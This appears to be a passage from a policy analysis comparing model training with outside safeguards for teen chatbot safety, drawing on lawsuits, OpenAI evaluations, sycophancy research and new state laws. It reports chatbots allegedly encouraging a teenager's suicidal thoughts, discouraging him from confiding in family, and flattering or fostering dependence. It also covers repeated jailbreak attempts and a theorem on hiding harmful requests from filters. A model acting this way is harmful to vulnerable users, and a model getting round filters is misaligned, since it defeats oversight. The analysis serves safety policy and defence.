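This reaches 13.6 when *d* is 0.2, so if more than a fifth of the conversations moved, minors would get more unsuitable replies under the ban than in the teen version. The ban would also lose its advantage if the share of minors who got past the age check rose from 12% to 34%, even if nobody went elsewhere.

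Supporters of exclusion could fairly object that this counts bad replies and ignores the teenager's relationship with the chatbot. A teen version that never wrote an unsuitable reply might still take up a teenager's evenings. A ban would at least free the evenings of teenagers who didn't look for a replacement, but the debate lacks a figure for how many that would be. A researcher could estimate this reasonably well by asking the same teenagers about all their chatbot use before and after the next service excludes them.

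## Do prompts and filters hold in long or evasive conversations?

A teenager who chats every evening can build up a conversation of hundreds of messages, but many safety tests use much shorter ones. The simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen*, for example, had at most 20 exchanges with each chatbot.

People who favour safeguards outside the model see long conversations as a reason to rely on them, because a model's behaviour can drift while a filter applies the same rule to the three-hundredth reply as to the first. Critics answer that a filter may check only a message or two at a time, so it can't detect that a chat about philosophy has slowly turned into one about whether life is worth living. The best-known lawsuit over a teenager's death partly supports each side.

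### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

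Their allegations describe a gradual change. Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework, and his use grew sharply over several months, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. The centre, which advised the family's lawyers, adds that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept the conversation going while self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. Fortune (2025) reported that the family also alleges OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. If so, the detector worked but the product lacked a rule for acting on its flags, which OpenAI could have added without retraining the model.

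OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also cited misuse of ChatGPT and limits on its liability, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The referrals don't contradict the family's account, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous reply later.

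OpenAI described this kind of failure on the day the family sued, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which does not name Adam. The company said that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later.

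OpenAI admitted a weakness in its model's training, which is a reason not to rely on training alone. But it also admitted that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The company promised to work on both problems.

The Raines want damages and a court order to prevent similar deaths, according to Malik's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman Sued Over Teen Suicide*. An order worded that broadly would let OpenAI choose between retraining the model and adding safeguards around it.

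In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI, with the company's support and over the Raines' opposition. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve until a new judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

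A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design. OpenAI can change two of the design features they object to, ChatGPT's memory and its round-the-clock availability, without changing the model. Two others, its flattery and its imitation of human empathy, depend much more on training.

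### How a system prompt can lose influence

The product sends the system prompt to the model again before every reply, so the instructions themselves don't fade. But the rest of the input keeps growing. A language model uses a calculation called attention to decide how much each earlier token should affect the next one, and the attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the system prompt has *m* tokens and the conversation has *n*, and that each prompt token gets *r* times the weight of a conversation token. The prompt's share of the attention is then

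share = rm / (rm + n).

If prompt tokens and conversation tokens get equal weight (*r* = 1), a 500-token prompt gets half the attention in a 500-token conversation, but only 1% once the conversation reaches 49,500 tokens. Keeping its share at half would require giving each prompt token 99 times the weight of a conversation token. Real models run many attention calculations at once, and training can make them give instructions extra weight, so a prompt's influence may fall less steeply than this. Still, a model that follows a prompt well in a short test may follow it less well three hours into a conversation.

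The model's earlier replies also serve as examples for its later ones. In pre-training, the model learned to continue text in the style of what came before. If its last 200 replies to a fifteen-year-old have been affectionate, another affectionate reply is a natural continuation, even if the system prompt forbids romance. Each small lapse stays in the input and can make the next one more likely. The same process could weaken refusals that the model learned in training, which would explain the problem OpenAI described.

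System prompts are a partial exception to the claim that safeguards outside the model stay fixed. They work only through the model, so they can weaken as its behavior drifts during a long conversation.

An operator can counter this by repeating the most important teen rules just before the newest message. Repetition helps with dilution but leaves the 200 affectionate replies in the conversation. Starting a new conversation removes them, and California's one-hour session limit may lead to more new conversations. But if the product carries nothing over, a new conversation also removes any earlier signs that the teenager was in trouble.

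### Why a filter can miss a gradual change

A filter that checks each message separately doesn't drift, because earlier checks don't affect later ones. For the same reason, it can't detect a gradual change across messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a message can seem harmless on its own even though the conversation as a whole is worrying.

One of the newer suits in the San Francisco group describes such a conversation. Charbel Habib alleges that his 15-year-old son used ChatGPT for schoolwork until he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT then allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor, and its replies became darker. Habib also describes repeated words that no sensible filter would block. He said that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's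 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

The boy later expressed suicidal thoughts, and he died in April 2026. By then the danger should have been visible in individual messages, so a filter's practice of checking messages one at a time could explain only the earlier part of what the suit describes. The San Francisco Focal reports that the family alleges ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. No court has tested the suit's allegations.

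A little arithmetic shows how much a filter loses by looking at one message at a time. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and suppose that a certain kind of gloomy remark is 1.5 times as common among them as among everyone else. After *k* such remarks, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds that the user is at risk are

odds = (0.0015 / 0.9985) × 1.5^k.

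One remark raises the probability from 0.15% to about 0.22%, which is far too low to justify acting. Ten remarks raise it to 8%, and twenty to 83%. A filter that scores each message separately would give each of the twenty a probability of about 0.22% and never act.

But remarks from the same person aren't really independent. A student writing a tragedy for her drama class could make all twenty remarks in an afternoon. A filter that only counted gloomy messages would produce many false alarms. To avoid them, it has to work out from the conversation what the messages are about, which is a task for a guard model.

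Reading the whole conversation also takes much more computing. If a guard model checks each message separately, it reads 200 messages in a 200-message conversation. If it rereads the whole conversation after each new message, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100, about a hundred times as many. A full check after every tenth message would reduce this to 2,100, but a dangerous turn could go unnoticed for up to nine messages. As in OpenAI's two-stage checks, an operator could run the full check only on conversations that a filter needing less computing has flagged, or that have lasted a long time.

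### Tests of long conversations

OpenAI now tests its models with simulated users whose messages depend on the model's earlier replies. The score is the share of all the model's replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Its older tests use conversations fixed in advance and score only the final reply. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and they cover users of all ages, unlike the separate under-18 tests.

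The table shows OpenAI's self-harm scores for both kinds of test. The two kinds count failures differently, so the useful comparison is between models within a column.

| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 0.937 | 0.967 |
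| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.934 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.932 | 0.911 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June model, the score in fixed conversations barely changed, but the score in simulated ones fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. That means the share of bad replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. A company that ran only the older, fixed-conversation test would have missed this. Scores for mental health and emotional reliance also fell slightly in the simulated conversations, but OpenAI found neither drop statistically significant.

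A small failure rate per reply adds up over a long conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 20 would be

1 − 0.967^20 ≈ 49%

for the June model and 1 − 0.901^20 ≈ 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An output filter that caught nine in ten bad replies would reduce these figures to about 6% and 18%. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the true figures are likely to be lower. But the example shows how much a fixed filter can help when a new model gets worse, and why even a good one isn't enough for someone who chats for hours.

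OpenAI did not see more bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new models with real users. The simulated users may push much harder than real people do, or serious self-harm conversations may be too rare for a trial to detect the change. In a trial with 100,000 users, about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If bad replies to that group rose from 1% to 3%, there would be only three more cases, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the models and investigate why the results from simulated and real users differed.

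The scores also complicate the case for training. The model's score in long conversations rose from 0.852 to 0.967 between the May and June updates, but its successor lost much of that gain in August. OpenAI may not have recovered the gain since, at least in its cheaper models. It found no significant difference on these tests between GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released in September, and the GPT-5.6 models they replaced.

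Different tests of long conversations can also give very different impressions. In October 2025, OpenAI described its updated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The later GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.816 for self-harm with the simulated users. The difference may come from the test rather than a decline in the model, because a simulated user can keep pressing on any weakness it finds.

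### Carrying warnings forward

A teenager might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday, then on Wednesday ask a question that is dangerous only because of what she said before. A filter would miss the connection even if it scanned all of Wednesday's conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes a note when a conversation raises a serious concern. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious risk. So far the summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

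The note lets the product keep a warning without rereading every old conversation. It is separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. California's exception for safety information would probably let an operator keep such notes about a child even when memory is turned off.

OpenAI tested the summaries along with other changes, including new training to help ChatGPT recognise gradual warning signs and use the summaries. The table shows how much safe responses improved on OpenAI's difficult test cases.

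| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. All four figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If a 50% improvement means 50% more safe responses, it could raise the share of safe responses from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%, which would still leave 40% of responses unsafe.

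The results also combine the effect of the notes, which come from outside the model that talks to the user, with the effect of OpenAI training that model to use them. A business that rents its model could have a guard model write similar notes and add them to the input, with instructions for using them. But it couldn't do the extra training, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the benefit the business would lose as a result.

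The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note recorded a line from a teenager's short story as her own feelings, ChatGPT might respond too cautiously when she next asked about medicines for a biology project. The time limit on notes reduces this risk. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so the notes don't seem to make everyday replies worse.

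By September 2026, OpenAI was using the name "safety context" for a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The company tested GPT-6 Astra with and without this safeguard on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message revealed the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on every test set. Gains without safety context would mean that the model itself had become better at noticing gradual danger, which would be useful in a first conversation, when there are no earlier warnings to draw on.

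Safety context can't help if the teenager opens a second account or chats without logging in, because the product can't connect the conversations. Better model training would still help her in those cases.

### Users who try to get past the safeguards

Some teenagers deliberately try to get replies that the rules forbid, and they can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that a safeguard blocks all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore has only about a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row.

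OpenAI measures this with automated attackers that adjust their approach over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in its training. These tests, too, leave out the finished product's classifiers.

An operator can also count a user's attempts across conversations, which a model with access to only one conversation can't do. After ten blocked requests on the same subject, for instance, the product could lower its thresholds for blocking on that account or ask a person to review it.

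### What the theory of filtering proves

The strongest theoretical argument against outside safeguards comes from cryptography. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that filters alone cannot make some models safe.

Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. It assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, has no access to the model's internal workings when in use, and must let through nearly all of a large and varied supply of harmless prompts. It also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Good candidates for such puzzles exist, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.

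Given these assumptions, for any such supply of harmless prompts there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts, for which the filter can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart:

P(filter accepts a harmful prompt) ≈ P(filter accepts a harmless prompt).

A harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the faster filter doesn't. A filter that accepts 99% of harmless prompts must then also accept about 99% of these harmful ones.

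A second theorem covers filters that check replies. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's replies are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, Ball and colleagues choose both the second model and the standard of harm, and they note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good filter for explicit self-harm instructions. They also extend the limits to some filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them.

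Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Their theorems support training less than this conclusion suggests, because they show only that models with this weakness can exist. The researchers accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. Their example is a 2016 attack on contracts that run on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves exploited a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million.

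That warning matters most when a skilled attacker has a lot to gain. A distressed fourteen-year-old doesn't use cryptography to hide her request, so a filter is more likely to miss it because it misclassifies her tone or lacks her messages from earlier days. The theorems set no limit on how far better classifiers and more context can reduce those mistakes. A teenager who copies an evasion method from the internet is closer to the attacker in the theory, but the operator can also find published methods and test its filters against them.

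An operator can also use a guard model with as much computing time as the chatbot. The main theorem doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes a filter much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a guard model would still use the untrusted chatbot. For a children's product, one good reason is that a second model may catch the first one's mistakes, even if neither is safe enough alone.

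The theorems also concern filters without access to the model's internals. A laboratory could build a classifier that reads the model's internal calculations while the model writes, without changing its weights. So even if the theory applied fully to today's chatbots, it would show that some filters need this access, which is a weaker requirement than retraining. A business that rents its model doesn't have this access and would have to rely on the laboratory to run such a filter.

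## Can flattery and emotional dependence be controlled without retraining?

Safeguards outside the model have the most trouble with flattery and emotional dependence, because the harm can build up through tone and repetition even when every reply looks harmless. A sensible filter would not block "I'm always here to listen", but the laws in California and New York cover the relationship that such lines help create.

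In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied how much a chatbot's tone matters to young adolescents. They showed two short conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each child. In both, classmates had ignored a student's ideas, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group. The "relational" chatbot added lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens", while the "transparent" one said that AI has no feelings and described what usually helps students.

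Among those who gave a preference or liked both equally, 67% of children chose the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one, compared with 53% and 29% of parents. Children rated the relational chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the transparent one 2.83. Those who preferred the relational style also had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, by at least half a standard deviation on both. The relational style seems to appeal most to children who may be most likely to depend on it. But the children read only two conversations of fewer than 200 words, so the study can't show that a relational chatbot makes anyone dependent.

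GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations from the researchers' prompts, so the same model could produce either tone without retraining. But it is harder to keep the plainer tone through 200 messages with a lonely teenager.

### Five behaviours, from easiest to hardest to detect

The table gives a reply that could cause trouble under the two states' laws for each of five behaviours, with a safer version.

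| Behaviour | Problem reply | Rewritten reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or have feelings | "I missed you today! I got so sad when you didn't write." | "Hello again. I'm an AI, so I don't miss people. Which subject is it today?" |
| Romantic language | "I love you too. You're all I think about." | "I'm an AI, so I can't love anyone or be in a relationship." |
| Discouraging breaks | "Already? Stay a bit longer. I hate it when you go." | "Good night. The essay outline is finished, so it can wait." |
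| Excessive praise | "This poem is amazing. You're a born writer!" | "The rain in the last verse echoes the first. The third line has two extra syllables." |
| Encouraging reliance | "You can always come to me. I get you better than they do." | "It makes sense that this upset you. A friend or teacher who knows the group could help you plan what to say." |

A claim to be human or to have feelings usually fits in one sentence, so a prompt can forbid it and an output classifier can catch most lapses. Limiting the chatbot's memory would prevent some claims that it missed the user but do little else. Retraining would mainly help late in long conversations, when the prompt has lost influence. Fiction would be hard for the classifier to handle and is also a problem for the law. New York's ban covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character, so an exercise in which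 students interview Abraham Lincoln might violate it even if nobody is fooled.

Romantic language is nearly as easy to detect, although the classifier needs access to the user's request to distinguish a declaration of love from help with a sonnet. Relying on a prompt alone is risky because affectionate replies already in the conversation make more of them likely. A memory limit makes it harder for a romance to continue from one day to the next, and retraining can make the model less likely to start one. OpenAI's updated rules for under-18s ban romantic roleplay and also tell ChatGPT not to use any romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

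Chatbots often discourage breaks at a predictable moment, when the user tries to leave. Seeming needy can also discourage breaks. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes AI companions that expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that simulated distress makes leaving harder because users both lose a source of comfort and feel they are neglecting someone who needs them.

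An operator can replace the model's reply to a goodbye with a fixed farewell, check the reply with a classifier, or prompt the model to accept every goodbye. A session limit ends the conversation whatever the model writes, and a memory limit keeps the chatbot from bringing up the user's earlier absences. Retraining therefore adds little when a user is leaving, but it could reduce appeals for attention mid-conversation, where there is no goodbye to trigger a check.

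Excessive praise is much harder to detect because it depends on what the child has done. A classifier has to judge a child's poem as well as the chatbot's reply, since calling it "amazing" may or may not be fair. Developers can prompt the model to comment on particular lines instead of judging the child's talent. They can also limit its memory so that it doesn't learn what a particular child likes to hear. Retraining can weaken the model's general tendency to flatter.

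Even a fairly accurate classifier would make too many mistakes to block praise automatically. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built an AI grader for inappropriate agreement that matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. Suppose a classifier for flattery is right about 92% of flattering replies and 92% of other replies, and that 9% of all replies are flattering. The share of its flags that are correct is then

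(0.09 × 0.92) / (0.09 × 0.92 + 0.91 × 0.08) ≈ 53%.

Blocking every flagged reply would remove nearly as many honest replies as flattering ones, but the same classifier could measure flattery well enough to guide improvements. If a new prompt halved the flattery, the share of replies flagged would fall from 15.6% to 11.8%, a difference that would be obvious over 10,000 replies. An operator could use the classifier to compare prompts or models, and to apply a stricter prompt in conversations where the share of flagged replies stays high.

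Encouraging emotional reliance is the hardest of the five to control. Hearing "You can always come to me" once may comfort a child, but hearing it every night may harm her, so the checker would need to track the pattern for weeks. Developers can prompt the model to mention other people who could help, and they can use a classifier to catch blatant lines such as "I get you better than they do". Limiting the model's memory weakens the sense of a continuing friendship, but the child can still return every night. Retraining could make the model encourage other relationships without being prompted to.

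*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of 368 prompts, tests whether a chatbot's replies reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries. An operator could use it to compare system prompts before release, but would still need to study real use over time to find out whether teenagers were becoming dependent.

### How training for approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can develop in training even if nobody wants it. The type of reinforcement learning that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used compares the scores of several replies to the same message. It calculates each reply's advantage:

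advantage = (reply's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a teenager shares a weak short story, and each reply's score is the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up. If 70% would approve of gushing praise and 60% of an honest critique, the critique gets a negative advantage whenever the two are compared. The model therefore learns to give gushing praise, even though most users would also approve of the critique.

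Human preferences don't always favour flattery this clearly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which isn't a problem. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, it was −2.3 points in the collection with the smallest overall difference, so a developer's choice of raters and instructions may matter a lot.

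AI graders can also introduce sycophancy. The team had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rule for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rules emphasising one of 20 values and others with rules emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%.

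This difference is modest, and the team deliberately chose values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, a developer training a model to be warm and supportive with teenagers could easily write a rule like the one for social harmony. That training could then increase flattery unless the grader also rewarded honest correction.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

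OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update with a new system prompt, then brought back the previous version of the model. OpenAI believes that several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

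Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. A trial that measures approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people often approve of flattery. OpenAI's release process did not then include a test for sycophancy.

Willison (2025) published leaked wording from the system prompt before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround while it replaced the model.

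The episode suggests that a prompt can reduce flattery within hours, but that OpenAI did not consider the prompt enough. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated "much of the negative impact" but published no sycophancy rates from before and after the prompt change, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. OpenAI began withdrawing the model the next day, which left little time to see whether the improvement would last.

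OpenAI solved the immediate problem by switching to an existing version of the model, so the episode doesn't prove that controlling flattery requires retraining. A business that rents its model could do the same if its supplier still offered the older version. But the switch worked only because earlier training had produced a less sycophantic model, and OpenAI planned to change both its training and its system prompts afterwards.

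### How much prompts, memory limits and training help

Researchers have tested several ways of reducing sycophancy, though mostly in studies that didn't include children. In *SyPS* (2026), Huang, Fu and Ren told nine open-weight models to make an independent judgment instead of following the user's view. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages that invited agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, where a classifier had found it in 25% of Claude's conversations, compared with 9% of all personal-guidance conversations.

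| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Instruction to judge independently | Agreement fell by 19.6 percentage points on statements with unsupported assumptions, but by only 4.2 on posts about moral conflicts |
| Keeping a user profile out of the input | Adding a profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average |
| Choosing a different model | Rates without a profile ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% |
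| Training aimed at relationship advice | The new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a stress test |

The instruction helped least on posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that the writers of these posts were in the wrong, and the posts were the most like a teenager's account of a quarrel. Huang and colleagues also found that models often became more sycophantic when the user asked for reassurance or sounded distressed, as an upset teenager might.

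The same kind of instruction can even backfire. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that it made a Llama model agree more, while two Claude models overcorrected and became more likely to disagree with the user than without it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model pushed to resist the user may also fail to change its answer when it should. An operator therefore needs to test an instruction on its own model, including in conversations where a teenager is right.

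The results on user profiles support limits on memory. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference, and a long conversation about science and maths slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect varied by model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, and the messages were designed to draw out sycophancy, so the figures don't show how often real users encounter it. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

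Choosing a different model could help far more than removing the profile. An operator that switched from the most sycophantic model tested to the least would reduce the sycophancy rate by almost 48 points without training anything. This option is useful to a business that rents its model, but it depends on a supplier having trained a less sycophantic one.

Anthropic used training to reduce Claude's sycophancy when users push back, a problem that prompts handle badly. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, twice the rate in other conversations. Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways people push back, had the model answer them, and used another copy of Claude to grade the answers. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic replies about relationships half as often as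 Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

This suggests that training can help a model change course after a conversation has gone wrong, when a prompt may have lost much of its influence. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and does not claim that this training caused the improvement. Its service is also for adults, so the results may not apply to fourteen-year-olds.

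Reducing sycophancy doesn't necessarily reduce emotional reliance. A chatbot can give a girl honest criticism of her essay, and she may still talk to no one else. In OpenAI's under-18 tests, the score for emotional reliance did not improve after the August teen training.

### Changing the tone inside the model without changing its weights

A technique called steering can change a model's tone more precisely than a prompt, without retraining. The operator adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal values while it writes:

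new values = original values + *λ* × steering vector.

A larger *λ* makes the effect stronger. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it belongs to the system layer. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents its model usually lacks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used steering in randomised trials to make a model more or less eager to form a relationship. Participants became most attached at a moderate steering strength (*λ* = 0.5) and less attached at the strongest (*λ* = 1), which put them off. If teenagers respond in the same way, a prompt that makes a gushing companion moderately affectionate could increase their attachment. The operator would have to reduce the affection much further, and check the effect on users as well as the wording of the replies.

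Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking model less with repeated use, but grew more distressed at separation from it. An operator that only asked teenagers whether they liked the chatbot could therefore miss increasing dependence.

### The dispute over New York's definitions

Supporters of New York's S9051B want to regulate a chatbot's design because harm can come from a relationship that develops over many conversations. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet supporting the bill, argues that constant availability, validation and emotional mirroring speed up attachment and can displace real relationships. It also argues that children who start by asking for homework help and move on to personal matters are more likely to treat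 a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. This is a reason to regulate general assistants as well as companion apps.

The sponsor's memo for a New York bill restricting AI chatbots for minors describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users neglect them (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The bill passed the Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

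The two chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiment show what the law might change. The relational one would probably violate it by writing "I care" and "I'm proud", which suggest human emotions, while the transparent one would mostly comply. The study doesn't establish that the plainer style is equally helpful. Supporters can point out that the children did not rate the transparent chatbot significantly less helpful, but the relational chatbot's lead in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than its statistically significant lead of 0.31 in trust.

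In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York business group, argues that the bill would effectively bar minors from useful tools, and that the poorest students would lose most because some rely on AI in place of a private tutor. The memo mainly addresses the January version of the bill. An amended version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), removed some of the main provisions the group opposed, and the final amendments removed others. The table compares the objections with the signed law.

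| Business Council's objection | Does it apply to the signed law? |
|---|---|
| Chatbots could not use "I", "my" or "me" | No |
| Injured users could sue, with a presumption that the chatbot contributed to self-harm | No, only the attorney general can enforce the law |
| Model developers would be liable for products they don't control | Mostly not, because the law now targets operators |
| The definition covers ordinary tools such as tutors and shopping assistants | Yes, unless a narrow exemption applies |
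| A tutor could not write "I think you did a great job" | Yes |
| The memory limit would disrupt customer service and saved preferences | Only in part, since it covers health and personal matters, and single-purpose customer-service bots are exempt |
| There is no exemption for education | Yes |
| Companies would have to check adults' ages | Yes, if they offer any of the restricted features |
| Companies get no chance to correct a mistake before facing penalties | Yes |

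The surviving objections vary in strength. The Business Council's claim that the ban on unsolicited emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?" is weak, because that question isn't about emotions. Its complaint about opinions is stronger. A tutor can comply by writing "the second step is correct" instead of "I think you did a great job", but a student who asks which of two essay topics is better might get a less direct answer.

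Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum raised her concern about broad and undefined terms when the governor signed the bill, so it applies to the final text. It matters especially for flattery, which the law bans but doesn't define. A guard model needs a written policy, so the operator has to decide whether "great question" counts. The operator risks penalties if its definition is too narrow, but one that is too broad blocks encouragement that a struggling student might need. The attorney general could reduce this problem by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable praise.

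The Business Council's memo does not mention a more serious problem with the memory rule. The signed text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), makes no exception for safety information. If a girl mentioned suicide on Monday, the rule, read literally, would stop ChatGPT from using a note about it when she returned on Wednesday. OpenAI could argue that New York's older crisis law allows or even requires it to use the note, but an explicit exception like California's would be safer for the girl.

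## Duties that concern training data and released weights

If an operator trains a new model on a fourteen-year-old's chatbot conversation about her parents' divorce, an output filter might stop the model from repeating her story to a stranger, but her words would still have influenced its weights. If a law forbids training on such conversations, the operator has to comply before training starts. Publishing a model's weights is just as hard to undo, because the developer can't filter the output of copies that other people run.

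### Training on children's conversations in California

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law will restrict what an operator can do with the girl's conversation. Section 21813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, permits purposes that include "maintaining" a service the child requested and protecting safety, but it does not list training. An operator that wants to train on her chats will therefore have to justify doing so under one of the listed purposes.

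"Maintaining" the service looks like a weak basis for training on children's chats. OpenAI already lets a linked parent stop it from training on a teenager's chats, and ChatGPT still works with that training off. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot needs regular retraining to stay useful, but it could use chats from its hundreds of millions of adult users instead. If courts read "necessary" strictly, OpenAI will have to turn off training by default for children in California.

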